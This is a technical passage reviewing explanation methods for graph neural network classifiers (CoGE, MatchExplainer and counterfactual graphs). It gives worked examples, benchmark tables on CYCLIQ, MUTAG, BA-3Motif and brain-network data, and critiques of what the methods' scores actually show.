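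The same-class reference alone would not have been enough for this. $L_{\text{same}}$ is 0.5 at both $m=0$ and $m=1$, because a target without its motif and a target without its background differ equally from a normal graph of the class. Equal weights lie exactly halfway between these two solutions, and $L_{\text{same}}$ does not favour either one.

### When the motif keeps its weight

The example works partly because the other class's motif lies on the far side of the background. Suppose we move that motif from −1 to 2 and leave everything else unchanged. Then $L_{\text{diff}}$ and the whole loss both equal $0.5+|m-0.5|$. This is smallest at $m=0.5$, so the weights stay equal and CoGE marks nothing. The target's motif nodes at 1 are now the closest match for the reference's nodes at 2, so taking weight off them would make the target less like the other class.

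The condition is the same in any number of dimensions, if each graph is half background and half motif and the two classes share the same background. When $m$ is below 0.5, adding a small amount of weight to the motif changes the loss in proportion to

$$\lVert z_{\text{motif}}-z_{\text{other}}\rVert-\lVert z_{\text{background}}-z_{\text{other}}\rVert$$

where $z_{\text{other}}$ is the embedding of the other class's motif. CoGE drains the motif only if this is positive, that is, only if the target's motif is farther from the other motif than the background is. Training tends to push the classes apart, which helps. But a house and a cycle are both loops attached to a tree, and a network could easily place them closer to each other than to the tree's dead ends.

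### Cycles and cliques

Faber and colleagues built a dataset called CYCLIQ to measure how well CoGE works. Each of its 2,000 graphs is a random tree with either cycles or cliques attached, and the label records which. As in BA-2motifs, the nodes carry no information, since each has the same vector of ten ones. The classifier was a five-layer graph convolutional network with embeddings of size 20. Faber and colleagues trained it on 1,600 graphs, and it classified 99% of the other 400 correctly.

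They then explained the 1,600 training graphs. For a graph with $x$ edges in its cycles or cliques, explanation accuracy is the fraction of the method's $x$ highest-ranked edges that belong to those cycles or cliques. They compared CoGE with random guessing, occlusion of whole nodes, sensitivity analysis (which measures how much small changes in the input affect the output) and GNNExplainer.

| Method | Cycles | Cliques | Average |
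|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Occlusion | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 0.36 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| CoGE | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.88 |

CoGE's lead comes mostly from the cycles, where the other methods do about as well as chance or worse. On cliques, all the methods do much better than chance, and CoGE is nearly perfect.

The scores for random guessing also show how large the motifs are, because a random choice of $x$ edges contains, on average, the same share of motif edges as the whole graph. In CYCLIQ, about 41% of the edges belong to the motif in cycle graphs and 58% in clique graphs. In BA-2motifs, the figures are 20% for cycles and 23% for houses, so CYCLIQ is an easier test in this respect. If we count chance as 0 and a perfect score as 1, CoGE gets 0.98 on cliques but only 0.63 on cycles.

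The condition derived above may explain the gap between the two classes. When the target contains a clique, the other class's motif is a cycle. Cycle nodes have two neighbours, like many nodes of a tree, so the clique is probably much farther from the cycle than the tree is. When the target contains a cycle, the other class's motif is a clique. The cycle nodes may be hardly farther from the clique than the tree nodes are, in which case CoGE gains little by taking weight off the cycle.

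It is also unclear what the correct explanation for a cycle graph is. A clique has more edges than a cycle with the same number of nodes, and the number of edges per node might be enough to tell the classes apart, as *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks* (Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda, 2024) found for BA-2motifs. A classifier that answers "cycle" whenever it finds no dense cluster does not use the cycle at all. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) addresses this problem, and *L2xGNN* (Serra and Niepert, 2022) cites it for the warning that the trained network's reason for a label may differ from the declared reason.

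### Removing parts of the loss

Faber and colleagues repeated the test with some terms left out. The table shows their results next to the loss in the worked example, with the different-class motif at −1.

| Terms kept | Example, $m=0$ | $m=0.5$ | $m=1$ | Cycles | Cliques | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-L_{\text{same}}$ | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| $-L_{\text{same}}+L_{\text{self}}$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
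| $L_{\text{diff}}$ | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| $L_{\text{diff}}+L_{\text{self}}$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| $L_{\text{diff}}-L_{\text{same}}$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| All three | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| All three, average embeddings | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

With same-class references only, the average accuracy on cliques is 0.60, barely above the 0.58 of random guessing, but the spread around that average is 0.35, compared with 0.13 for guessing. As the worked example would lead us to expect, the method marks most of the clique in some graphs and the tree in others, so the average is near chance.

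Most of the accuracy comes from the different-class references. On cliques, $L_{\text{diff}}$ alone reaches 0.99, which leaves almost no room for the other terms to improve it. On cycles, adding $L_{\text{self}}$ to $L_{\text{diff}}$ raises the accuracy by 0.01 and subtracting $L_{\text{same}}$ raises it by 0.05, but doing both raises it by 0.13.

The triangle inequality, which exact transport distances obey, gives a reason to expect the terms to work better together. It means that a change of weights can never lower $L_{\text{diff}}$, or raise $L_{\text{same}}$, by more than it raises $L_{\text{self}}$. With $L_{\text{self}}$ and only one class of reference, therefore, no choice of weights is better than equal weights. The other class helps in the example, where $L_{\text{diff}}+L_{\text{self}}$ is 1 for every $m$ from 0 to 0.5 and subtracting $L_{\text{same}}$ makes $m=0$ the best of these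 values.

In practice $L_{\text{diff}}+L_{\text{self}}$ still reached 0.82, although by this argument minimizing it should not change the weights at all. The likely cause is GeomLoss, the library that computes CoGE's distances. It can smooth the transport distance, and then very small weight changes, which are enough to rank the nodes, add almost nothing to $L_{\text{self}}$.

The last row replaces optimal transport with the distance between weighted averages of the node embeddings. On cycles the accuracy falls to 0.45, close to chance. This weakness does not appear in the worked example because all the differences there lie in one direction, so the averages give the same loss as transport. In a real graph, the differences can partly cancel in the average, as they did for butane and isobutane.

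### A molecule and a discussion thread

For real data, the evidence consists of pictures. Faber and colleagues trained a classifier on the 4,337 molecules of Mutagenicity, which they call MUTAG, and showed one mutagenic molecule beside two references from each class. CoGE marks the nitro group most strongly, and it also marks a nearby carbon atom next to an oxygen atom. A few non-mutagenic molecules also have a nitro group, but according to the paper, only the mutagenic examples contain both features.

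The combination is more interesting than the nitro group, which chemists would already expect, because it may separate the classes better. But the paper gives neither the number of molecules that contain the combination nor an accuracy score for the dataset, so readers cannot tell whether this molecule is typical.

The second picture comes from REDDIT-BINARY, a set of 2,000 threads in which nodes are users and each thread is labelled as question-and-answer or open discussion. In a question-and-answer thread, CoGE marks two central users and the people connected to both. This makes sense because a few experts answer most of the questions in such threads, whereas a discussion usually has a single centre and a deeper tree of replies. Here too, the evidence is limited to one graph.

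### From node weights to edges

CoGE weights nodes, but GNNExplainer scores edges. To compare them on CYCLIQ, Faber and colleagues scored each edge by adding the importance of its two end nodes. An edge between two nodes of high importance therefore gets a high score even if the edge itself does not matter.

In BA-2motifs, for example, all five nodes of a house can differ from those of a cycle. If CoGE lowers their weights equally, all six edges of the house get the same score. A benchmark that counts the whole house as the correct answer would give this explanation a perfect score, although it does not single out the crossbar. The crossbar would rank first only if its two ends lost more weight than the other three nodes, which depends on how the network embeds them.

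In deeper networks, a node's embedding depends on more distant nodes. In the five-layer network that Faber and colleagues used, the embedding of a tree node up to five steps from a clique can contain information about the clique. Such a node may well have counterparts in other clique graphs and none in cycle graphs, so CoGE may mark it too. To find out whether a particular bond decides a molecule's class, one has to change that bond and run the classifier again, and the change should leave a plausible molecule.

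### Later evidence on the distribution problem

Since 2020, researchers have measured the problem that motivated CoGE. Most explainers multiply each edge by a number between 0 and 1, called a mask, and adjust the masks based on the classifier's output. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, tested how these fractional edges affect a classifier trained only on whole edges. On BA-2motifs, the classifier's accuracy was high only when the masks of both motif and base were close to 1. In one graph, masks of 0.9 for the motif and 0.3 for the base changed a correct prediction to a wrong one, even though a good explanation would give the motif high masks and the base low ones.

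On MUTAG, they found that the classifier stayed accurate when the ground-truth edges had small masks and the other edges had large ones. They suggest that the classifier relies on the background of the molecule. If so, an explainer that marks the background may correctly explain the classifier even though it scores badly against the ground truth.

*NICE* traces part of the problem to the masks themselves. Its researchers masked graphs according to the ground-truth explanation, so that no error in choosing the edges could interfere, and the graph embeddings still moved away from those of the intact graphs. Multiplying a message by a number below 1 makes it shorter. If edge $e$ has the mask $\rho_e$ and carries a share $\eta_e$ of the total squared length of the messages in a layer, masking reduces the average squared length to at most

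$$1-\sum_e(1-\rho_e^2)\,\eta_e$$

of its original value. Take the masks from the failed BA-2motifs example. A house graph has six edges in the house and 20 outside it, and if all 26 carry equal shares, the messages keep only about 26% of their squared length. The loss builds up from layer to layer. A changed prediction may therefore mean that the masked edges mattered, or just that the signal became too weak.

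There are several remedies, but all have problems. Chen and colleagues train a substitute classifier that can handle fractional edges. They run an explainer, give random high weights to the edges it marks and random low weights to the others, and train the substitute on these graphs and the originals. They then explain the substitute, mark fewer edges, and repeat the procedure up to three times. With the explainer of Luo and colleagues, the chance that a ground-truth edge outranks another edge rose from 0.672 to 0.758 on BA-2motifs and from 0.533 to 0.774 on MUTAG. The improved results still varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.232 on BA-2motifs.

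However, the explanation now belongs to a different network. Chen and colleagues prove that the two networks share an explanation if both are close to the best possible accuracy and the task has only one valid explanation. BA-2motifs does not meet the second condition. Fontanesi and colleagues trained three types of network on it, and all reached perfect accuracy. They found that one had learned to separate the classes by how many neighbours the nodes have instead of by the motif.

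*NICE* keeps the original classifier and replaces masking with noise. It mixes each message with a random vector of the same length, which weakens the information but preserves the average squared length. With ground-truth explanations on two tasks about rings in molecules, this reduced the shift in the embeddings by 71% and the drop in the prediction by 79% on average. But the classifier was not trained on messages in random directions either, even if their length is normal. On one of the tasks, the prediction dropped by 0.14 when the ground-truth edges stayed clean and by 0.13 when randomly chosen edges did, so an analyst could not have used the drop to tell the right explanation from a random one.

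*RAW-Explainer* describes evaluators trained on graphs with randomly missing edges, and warns that deleting edges uniformly may prepare them for the wrong kinds of graph. Serra and Niepert avoid this mismatch with a classifier that selects a subgraph and passes messages only along its edges, both in training and afterwards.

CoGE has had little follow-up. No independent group seems to have published a replication of the CYCLIQ experiment, and neither Chen and colleagues nor *NICE* tests CoGE. Its measured advantage rests on one artificial dataset and one type of network.

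### The reweighted target is not a real graph

Unlike occlusion, CoGE never requires the classifier to process a graph unlike those it was trained on. It changes the weights after message passing, so every embedding comes from an intact graph. However, the reweighted target is not itself a graph, so CoGE does not produce a graph that fits the training distribution.

If CoGE takes all the weight off a house, the tree nodes beside it keep their weight, and their embeddings are still computed partly from the house. No graph without a house would produce this set of embeddings. $L_{\text{diff}}$ measures how far such a set is from real graphs of the other class, so a small distance does not show that a real graph without the house would be equally close.

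A more serious gap is that CoGE's loss does not include the prediction. It uses the network's node embeddings but not its classifier head. Suppose each embedding has two numbers and the head uses only the first. If a substructure changes only the second number, and is common in one class but rare in the other, the loss favors marking it even though it has no influence on the decision. Training does little to preserve information that the head does not use, but that information can still remain in the embeddings. CoGE also never uses the predicted class, because it groups its references by true label.

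An analyst can partly close this gap without editing the graph. A classifier that averages node embeddings pools them as $\sum_i w_i z_i$ with equal weights. The analyst can replace these with CoGE's weights and pass the new sum to the classifier's head to see whether the marked nodes affect the prediction. If the prediction hardly changes, CoGE has marked a difference between the classes that the classifier does not use.

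The prediction may not flip even when the explanation is right. In the worked example, the pooled value is 0.5 for the intact target and −0.5 for the different-class reference. Draining the motif brings the target to 0, halfway between them, because the target loses its own motif without gaining the other one. The head may also not have been trained on pooled vectors like this one, so its output is somewhat suspect, for the same reason as its output for a graph with a missing edge.

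## Finding the part shared with same-class graphs

CoGE compares the target with graphs of both classes, but its loss does not use the classifier's prediction. MatchExplainer, presented in *Rethinking Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Non-parametric Subgraph Matching* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023), uses the prediction at several points but compares the target only with graphs of its own class. It looks for the part of the target that best matches a part of another graph with the same predicted class.

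### Earlier ways to find what a class shares

GNNExplainer, which marks a part of each graph in isolation, already came with a way to combine its explanations into a picture of a whole class. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, start from the member of the class whose embedding is closest to the class average. They then align the explanation subgraph of every other member with the explanation subgraph of this reference. If $A$ and $X$ hold the edges and node features of one explanation, and $A^*$ and $X^*$ those of the reference's explanation, the best alignment $P$ minimizes

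$$|P^{T}AP-A^{*}|+|P^{T}X-X^{*}|$$

$P$ is a table of soft correspondences between the nodes of the two subgraphs. The median of the aligned edge tables gives a prototype, which keeps roughly the edges that appear in at least half of the explanations. For mutagenic molecules, the prototype included the nitro group.

This procedure compares graphs only after explaining them, so it cannot recover anything the individual explanations missed. It also relies on Ying and colleagues' stated assumption that members of a class share common characteristics.

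*PAGE* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2022) explains a class through a common subgraph instead of explaining individual graphs. It clusters the embeddings of the class's graphs, selects some of the graphs, and searches for groups of nodes whose embeddings closely match across them. MatchExplainer explains a single target graph and compares it with one reference graph at a time.

### Matching K nodes

The analyst first decides how many nodes, $K$, the explanation should have. MatchExplainer takes a reference graph $G'$ with at least $K$ nodes and the same predicted class as the target $G$. It runs the classifier's message passing on both intact graphs and calculates the distance $D_{ij}$ between the embeddings of every target node $i$ and every reference node $j$. The aim is to choose $K$ nodes from each graph and pair them so that the total distance is as small as possible:

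$$\min_{G_S\subset G,\ G'_S\subset G'}\ \min_{T}\ \sum_{i\in G_S}\sum_{j\in G'_S}T_{ij}D_{ij}$$

$T_{ij}$ is 1 if nodes $i$ and $j$ form a pair and 0 otherwise, and every chosen node belongs to exactly one pair. Nodes outside $G_S$ don't contribute to the distance, unlike in optimal transport, where every node of the target does. Two graphs can therefore match perfectly in one part even if they have nothing else in common.

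MatchExplainer pairs nodes greedily. It pairs the two closest nodes, sets them aside, and repeats with the remaining nodes until it has $K$ pairs. This can miss the pairing with the smallest total distance. Suppose the target has nodes at 0, 3 and 10.5, the reference has nodes at 2 and 6, and $K=2$. The greedy search pairs 3 with 2, then 10.5 with 6, for a total of 5.5. Pairing 0 with 2 and 3 with 6 gives a total of 5 and marks the target nodes at 0 and 3 instead of those at 3 and 10.5.

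The matching objective only adds up distances between nodes, so standard assignment algorithms can minimize it exactly in polynomial time. Wu and colleagues use a greedy search because, they say, graph matching is NP-hard, but that is true of versions that also compare edges. Their matching uses edges only through the embeddings, so the $K$ marked nodes may be scattered over the target instead of forming one connected piece.

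### From many matches to one explanation

Each match gives a candidate explanation. MatchExplainer cuts the $K$ nodes out of the target, gives this subgraph to the classifier, and keeps the candidate only if the predicted class stays the same. It repeats the matching and this class check for every eligible graph in the reference pool $\mathcal D$. Of the candidates that pass, it returns the one whose removal from the target lowers the class score most:

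$$\Delta=h^{c}(G)-h^{c}(G-G_S)$$

where $h^{c}$ is the classifier's score for class $c$. Both the class check and the removal score require the classifier to process cut-up graphs, which may be unlike anything in its training data, as the comparison with occlusion showed.

Wu and colleagues define $c$ as the target's true class, although they choose the references by predicted class. This is a problem when the classifier is wrong. Suppose it labels a harmless molecule mutagenic. The class check keeps candidates that the classifier labels mutagenic, but the removal score favours the candidate whose removal most lowers the score for "harmless". With two classes, removing that candidate also gives the molecule the highest score for "mutagenic", so the candidate is a poor explanation of the mistake. Using the predicted class for $c$ would fix this.

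A target can have several explanations because each reference may match a different part of it. For example, a molecule with both a nitro and an amino group may match one reference at the nitro group and another at the amino group. If either group alone is enough for the classifier to predict that the molecule is mutagenic, both are valid explanations. Wu and colleagues conclude that a prediction can have more than one determinant. But some of the variety only reflects which graphs happen to be in the pool.

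The removal score works badly when either group is enough for the prediction. Removing the nitro group hardly changes the prediction, because the amino group is still there. Each valid explanation then gets a low score, and a candidate that breaks the molecule into strange fragments may score higher. An analyst who suspects several causes would do better to look at all the candidates that pass the class check.

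MatchExplainer takes $O(K|\mathcal D|)$ steps, or $K$ greedy steps for each graph in the pool. This count leaves out the work within each step, which has to find the smallest entry in a table of distances. The classifier also has to run once on every candidate, and again on the remainder of the target for every candidate that passes. MatchExplainer needs no training. It took 0.485 seconds per graph on MUTAG and 7.687 seconds on BA-3Motif, an artificial dataset of 3,000 graphs that uses a grid motif as well as the house and the cycle.

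At that rate, MatchExplainer would process only 29 graphs in the 224.7 seconds that Wu and colleagues report as its total for BA-3Motif. The totals for GNNExplainer and two other rivals each correspond to about 400 graphs, which would take MatchExplainer about 51 minutes.

### The argument from shared information

Wu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect the shared part to be the right explanation. It uses mutual information, $I(A,B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces the uncertainty about $B$. Let $T_h$ stand for what the classifier has learned about its task. An explanation is "sufficient" for a given reference if it keeps all the information about $T_h$ that the target shares with the reference, and "minimal" if it keeps as little else as possible. For the minimal sufficient explanation $G_{\min}$,

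$$I(G,T_h)=I(G_{\min},T_h)+I(G,T_h\mid G')$$

The left side is all the relevant information in the target. The first term on the right is the part the target shares with the reference, and the last term is the part the reference lacks. These two terms have a fixed sum, so a reference that increases the first reduces the last. In the ideal case, the target and the reference share everything that decided the class.

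The equation comes from *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning*, in which Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022) drew nearly the opposite lesson from it. They studied networks that learn by comparing two views of the same data, and used the last term to show how much such a network loses by keeping only what the views share. For example, a video and its soundtrack share enough information to identify someone but not to track a moving object. They call the assumption that nearly all relevant information is shared "overly idealistic", and they improved the networks' performance by making them keep more of the information that the views don't share.

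The same loss can occur with molecules. If a classifier responds to both a nitro group and an epoxide in the target, and the reference has only the nitro group, the epoxide belongs to the last term and drops out of the explanation. Trying many references helps only if one of them contains both groups.

A more basic difficulty is that MatchExplainer minimizes the distance between embeddings instead of measuring information, and Wu and colleagues do not show that a small distance means much shared information about the class. Suppose that 80% of mutagenic and 80% of harmless molecules have a carbon ring, while 60% of mutagenic and 10% of harmless molecules have a nitro group. If the classes are equally large, knowing whether a molecule has a ring gives 0 bits of information about its class, and knowing whether it has a nitro group gives about 0.21 bits. Calculating either figure requires the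 frequencies in both classes. The matching step uses graphs from only one class, so it cannot identify the ring as irrelevant.

### The shared carbon ring

For example, suppose the target is nitrobenzene, a ring of six carbon atoms with a nitro group. Each atom's embedding counts the carbon, nitrogen and oxygen atoms among itself and its neighbours, leaving out hydrogen. Suppose also that the classifier responds to nitro and amino groups. It then classifies the target, aniline (a ring with an amino group) and 4-nitrotoluene (a ring with a nitro group and a methyl group) as mutagenic. It classifies toluene, a ring with only a methyl group, as harmless. The last three columns give the distance from each atom of the target to the closest atom of each reference.

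| Atoms of the target | Embedding | Aniline | 4-Nitrotoluene | Toluene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five ring carbons | (3, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring carbon bonded to nitrogen | (3, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Nitrogen | (1, 1, 2) | 2 | 0 | 2.45 |
| Two oxygens | (0, 1, 1) | 1.41 | 0 | 2.45 |

With aniline as the reference and $K=6$, MatchExplainer marks exactly the carbon ring because the two molecules have it in common, even though they belong to the same class for different reasons.

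The other mutagenic reference, 4-nitrotoluene, does have a nitro group, but the matching still does not identify the target's nitro group. With $K=3$, all 84 ways to choose three of the target's nine atoms have a total distance of zero, and only one of them is the nitro group.

The class check can catch some of these errors. The ring cut from the target is benzene, and if the classifier labels benzene harmless, MatchExplainer discards the candidate. The cut also changes the embeddings used for the match. The carbon next to the nitrogen had the embedding (3, 1, 0) when it was matched to aniline, but without the nitrogen its embedding becomes (3, 0, 0).

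The check does not help when a candidate contains the nitro group and part of the ring. Because of the nitro group, such a candidate keeps its class and removing the candidate lowers the class score, so the ring atoms stay in the explanation without contributing anything. This is likely to happen whenever $K$ is larger than the motif. Wu and colleagues illustrate their method on molecules with half of the nodes highlighted. In a 30-atom molecule with one nitro group, at least 12 of the 15 highlighted atoms would be outside that group.

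Comparing the target with toluene, a harmless molecule, reveals the error. Five of the target's six ring carbons have exact counterparts in toluene, so those carbons cannot distinguish the two molecules. The nitro group and the carbon it is bonded to have no exact counterpart in toluene. An analyst could add this comparison to MatchExplainer with little extra computation, by matching the target with a few graphs of the other class and removing any atom that matches them as well as it matches graphs of the target's own class.

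When GNNExplainer marked the ring in a mutagenic molecule, Ying and colleagues counted this as correct, and they criticized other methods for missing the ring. Luo and colleagues objected to such results. The comparison with toluene supports their objection, though the classifier may still have used the ring.

### What the scores reward

MatchExplainer scored higher than all its rivals on four datasets. The main measure is ACC-AUC, which Wu and colleagues took from *Towards Multi-Grained Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues), the paper that introduced a rival called ReFine. To calculate it, one gives the classifier only the part of each graph that the method ranks highest and measures the share of predictions that stay the same. ACC-AUC is the average of this share over ten sizes of that part, from 10% of the graph to all of it.

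Recall@5 is the fraction of the motif's edges ranked in the explanation's top five, averaged over the graphs. It requires a known motif, so only BA-3Motif has a score.

| Method | MUTAG, ACC-AUC | Street and farm scenes, ACC-AUC | Handwritten digits, ACC-AUC | BA-3Motif, ACC-AUC | BA-3Motif, Recall@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.895 | 0.895 | 0.535 | 0.528 | 0.157 |
| Luo and colleagues | 0.631 | 0.790 | 0.504 | 0.586 | 0.293 |
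| ReFine, as first published | 0.955 | 0.914 | 0.636 | 0.630 | 0.304 |
| MatchExplainer | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.938 | 0.634 | 0.305 |

The scores are not fully comparable, because Wu and colleagues copied most of the rivals' scores from the ReFine paper, where the methods explained a different trained classifier. The ReFine paper reports 100% test accuracy for its classifier on the molecules, while the classifier that MatchExplainer explained reached about 82%. ReFine also keeps a percentage of the edges, whereas MatchExplainer keeps a percentage of the nodes.

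The class check matters more. A candidate passes if the classifier gives the cut-out subgraph the target's class, which is almost exactly what ACC-AUC measures. The competing methods are also trained to keep the class, but they submit one subgraph of each size, whereas MatchExplainer can try one for every reference in the pool. If each of 500 candidates had a 1% chance of keeping the class, and the chances were independent, at least one would succeed for 99.3% of targets. In line with this, enlarging the pool for handwritten digits from a tenth of the available graphs to all of them raised the score from 0.938 to 0.972. A useful control would be to run the class check on the same number of randomly chosen subgraphs.

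A high score therefore does not necessarily mean that MatchExplainer found the motif. On MUTAG, a subgraph without the nitro group can pass the class check if the background is enough to keep the prediction, as the masking experiment by Chen and colleagues suggested.

The results on BA-3Motif show the opposite problem. With 10%, 20% or 30% of the nodes, MatchExplainer preserved the prediction for only 31% of the graphs, and it needed 70% of the nodes to reach 97%. A graph counts as a success if any candidate passes, so for the other 69%, none of the many references can have produced a passing candidate. The dataset has three classes and 31% is close to a third, so the most likely explanation is that the classifier puts nearly every small fragment in the same class. Wu and colleagues instead attribute the low scores to the motifs' large share of each graph. In either case, the measure depends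 heavily on how the classifier treats fragments.

BA-3Motif is also the dataset on which MatchExplainer barely leads ReFine's published results, by 0.004 on ACC-AUC and 0.001 on Recall@5. The gap looks larger against Wu and colleagues' rerun of ReFine, which scored 0.576 on ACC-AUC and 0.297 on Recall@5.

The recall of 0.305 is low, but five-edge explanations can't reach a recall of 1 on average. A house has six edges and a three-by-three grid has twelve, so five edges cover at most 83% of the house and 42% of the grid. If the cycle has five nodes and the motifs are equally common, the highest possible average recall is 0.75, or half that if each edge is counted in both directions.

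Some evidence for MatchExplainer does not depend on the class check. Wu and colleagues trained new classifiers on graphs with a few nodes dropped, a common way to prevent overfitting. On MUTAG, one type of network reached 82.8% accuracy when trained on intact graphs and 83.2% when random nodes were dropped. Accuracy rose to 84.4% when only nodes outside the matched part were dropped, and fell to 80.3% when nodes inside it were dropped. The matched part therefore contains information about the class. But it made up 95% of each graph, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the ring or the nitro group supplied that information.

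Results from ReFine hint that graphs from other classes could improve explanations. ReFine trains a separate network for each class to weight the edges, and one term in its loss makes the weighted graphs more alike within a class and less alike between classes. Wang, Wu and colleagues tested this term in a version without the final adjustment to each target. Adding it raised Recall@5 on BA-3Motif from 0.248 to 0.299, but raised ACC-AUC only from 0.610 to 0.616. The term helped to find the motif, though part of the gain may come from the comparisons within a class.

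## Using the nearest graph of another class

MatchExplainer leaves shared background in its explanations because it never compares the target with graphs of another class. The opposite approach compares the target with a counterfactual graph, the closest graph that the classifier assigns to a different class. The differences between these graphs support statements like "if this molecule had a nitro group, the classifier would label it mutagenic".

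### Definition and alignment

Abrate and Bonchi (2021), in *Counterfactual Graphs for Explainable Classification of Brain Networks*, give a formal definition. For a classifier $f$ and a target $G$, the best counterfactual graph is

$$G^{*}=\arg\min_{H:\,f(H)\neq f(G)} d(G,H),\qquad d(G,H)=|E_G\setminus E_H|+|E_H\setminus E_G|$$

where $E_G$ and $E_H$ are the edges of the two graphs. The distance counts the edges that only one of them has. Those found only in the target are edges whose presence matters to the classification, and those found only in the counterfactual are edges whose absence matters.

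To count these edges, the analyst must know which nodes in the two graphs correspond. This is easy in brain networks, because every node is a named region that appears in every graph. Atoms have no such names, so molecules need to be aligned first. The sequence of edits with the lowest total weight, which also defines graph edit distance, provides an alignment. For toluene and nitrobenzene, this alignment pairs the methyl carbon with the nitrogen, and the only differences are that changed atom and two added oxygens. If the analyst rotates one ring by a single position, the comparison also falsely shows a bond disappearing from one carbon and another appearing on its neighbour.

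With more than two classes, a target can have a nearest counterfactual in each of the other classes. Prado-Romero, Prenkaj and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Graph Counterfactual Explanations*, define the explanation as the set of all these counterfactuals.

### Searching a dataset or editing the target

The survey sorts methods by how they obtain the counterfactual. Search methods look for it in a dataset, using a criterion such as similarity. Heuristic methods edit the target by a fixed policy until its class changes. Learning methods train a mask, an agent or a generative model to produce the new graph. Only one of the 15 methods that Prado-Romero and colleagues compare counts as a search method, and it explains the classes of nodes, not of whole graphs.

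CoGE's rule of using only existing graphs allows a simple search method, which is to return the nearest graph in the dataset that the classifier puts in another class. This method requires no optimization and is a natural baseline for more elaborate methods.

A graph found this way is real, but it may differ from the target in many irrelevant ways. Suppose a house graph and the nearest cycle graph share 14 of the 19 edges in their bases. The comparison then shows five missing base edges, five added ones and the missing crossbar. Only the crossbar matters, but the comparison doesn't distinguish it from the other ten differences.

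Editing a graph can produce a much closer counterfactual, here by deleting only the crossbar. Abrate and Bonchi argue that a close counterfactual is also realistic, because it cannot be far from a real graph. But a single edit can make a graph unrealistic, for example by giving a carbon atom a fifth bond.

### Distances between brain networks

Abrate and Bonchi tested both approaches on brain scans. In their graphs, each node is a brain region, and an edge joins two regions whose activity is strongly correlated. One dataset covers children under nine, 49 with autism spectrum disorder and 52 without, and its graphs have 116 nodes each. The other covers 190 people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and 330 without, and its graphs have 190 nodes each.

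Their dataset search covers only graphs whose recorded label is the opposite of the target's predicted class. It returns the nearest one that the classifier also puts in that class. The average distance was about 1,000 edges for the autism data and 2,250 for the ADHD data.

These distances are large. Abrate and Bonchi set the edge threshold at the 90th percentile of the correlations, so a typical autism network has about 667 of the 6,670 possible edges. Two networks of that size that differ in 1,000 edges have only about 167 in common. The nearest real counterfactual therefore shares about a quarter of the target's edges, and a list of 1,000 differences explains very little.

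Their editing method has two phases. The forward phase adds or removes five random edges at a time until the class changes. The backward phase then moves the new graph back toward the target by restoring edges where the two still differ, keeping each change only if the graph stays in the other class. If restoring several edges at once fails, it tries fewer. It stops when it cannot restore any single edge without losing the new class, or after 2,000 calls to the classifier.

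The table shows the results for four classifiers of the autism data. Each classifier turns a network into a vector in a different way. Some values are not whole numbers because each is based on averages over five runs.

| Classifier | Median edits | 90th percentile of edits | Median uses of the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoders | 3.8 | 9.2 | 141 |
| Contrast Subgraphs | 9 | 19.8 | 157 |
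| Graph2Vec | 33.5 | 207.4 | 182 |
| Sub2Vec | 134 | 476 | 300 |

All four medians are far below 1,000. Access to a dataset still helped, because when the method preferred edges that are more common in one class than in the other, it used the classifier fewer times and ended at similar distances.

Abrate and Bonchi checked how close the method comes to the best possible answer by using a simple classifier that counts the edges within two groups of regions and separates the classes with a straight line. This let them calculate the nearest counterfactual geometrically. The edited graphs were on average only 1.83 edits away from it.

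In these experiments, the backward phase always started from an edited graph, but it could also start from a graph in the dataset. In the example with 11 differences, the backward phase would restore the ten base edges and leave the crossbar out if the classifier responds only to the motif. The explanation would then be short, but the resulting graph would no longer be one from the dataset.

Abrate and Bonchi consider closer counterfactuals better explanations, and suggest preferring classifiers that have them. This preference calls for caution because brain scans are noisy, and a median of 3.8 edits is about 0.6% of a network's edges. If changing so few edges changes whether a child is classified as autistic, the classification may depend on measurement error.

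### Showing what the target lacks

A counterfactual graph can contain edges that the target lacks, whereas a highlighted part of the target cannot. For one child whom a classifier labelled autistic, Abrate and Bonchi collected statistics over many counterfactuals. Many of the most frequently added edges were in the frontal lobe, and many of the most frequently removed ones were in the deep grey matter. The classifier seems to have relied partly on missing frontal connections, which highlighting parts of the child's network could not have shown.

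Lu and colleagues built an artificial dataset, BA-Neg, in which such evidence is essential. It has four classes of 300 graphs each: graphs with a house motif, with a five-node cycle, with both, and with neither. Highlighting part of a graph cannot explain why it belongs to the last class, because graphs in that class contain only the kind of base structure found in every class. Highlighting the house in a house-only graph is not enough to explain its class either, since graphs with both motifs also have a house.

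Counterfactuals from different classes can supply the part of a class's rule that a single counterfactual misses. If a target contains a house but no cycle, the nearest graph with neither motif lacks the house, so the house's presence matters. The nearest graph with both motifs has an additional cycle, so the cycle's absence matters. Together, the two comparisons give the full rule for the class, "a house and no cycle".

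Lu and colleagues tested how much the absence of subgraphs matters with a different kind of explainer, which imitates a classifier's output using logical rules about subgraphs. On BA-Neg, the probabilities from the rules had 92.3% agreement with the classifier's, but only 71.6% without the rules about absent subgraphs. On BA-2motifs, where the presence of one motif already implies the absence of the other, removing those rules reduced agreement only from 97.2% to 94.8%.

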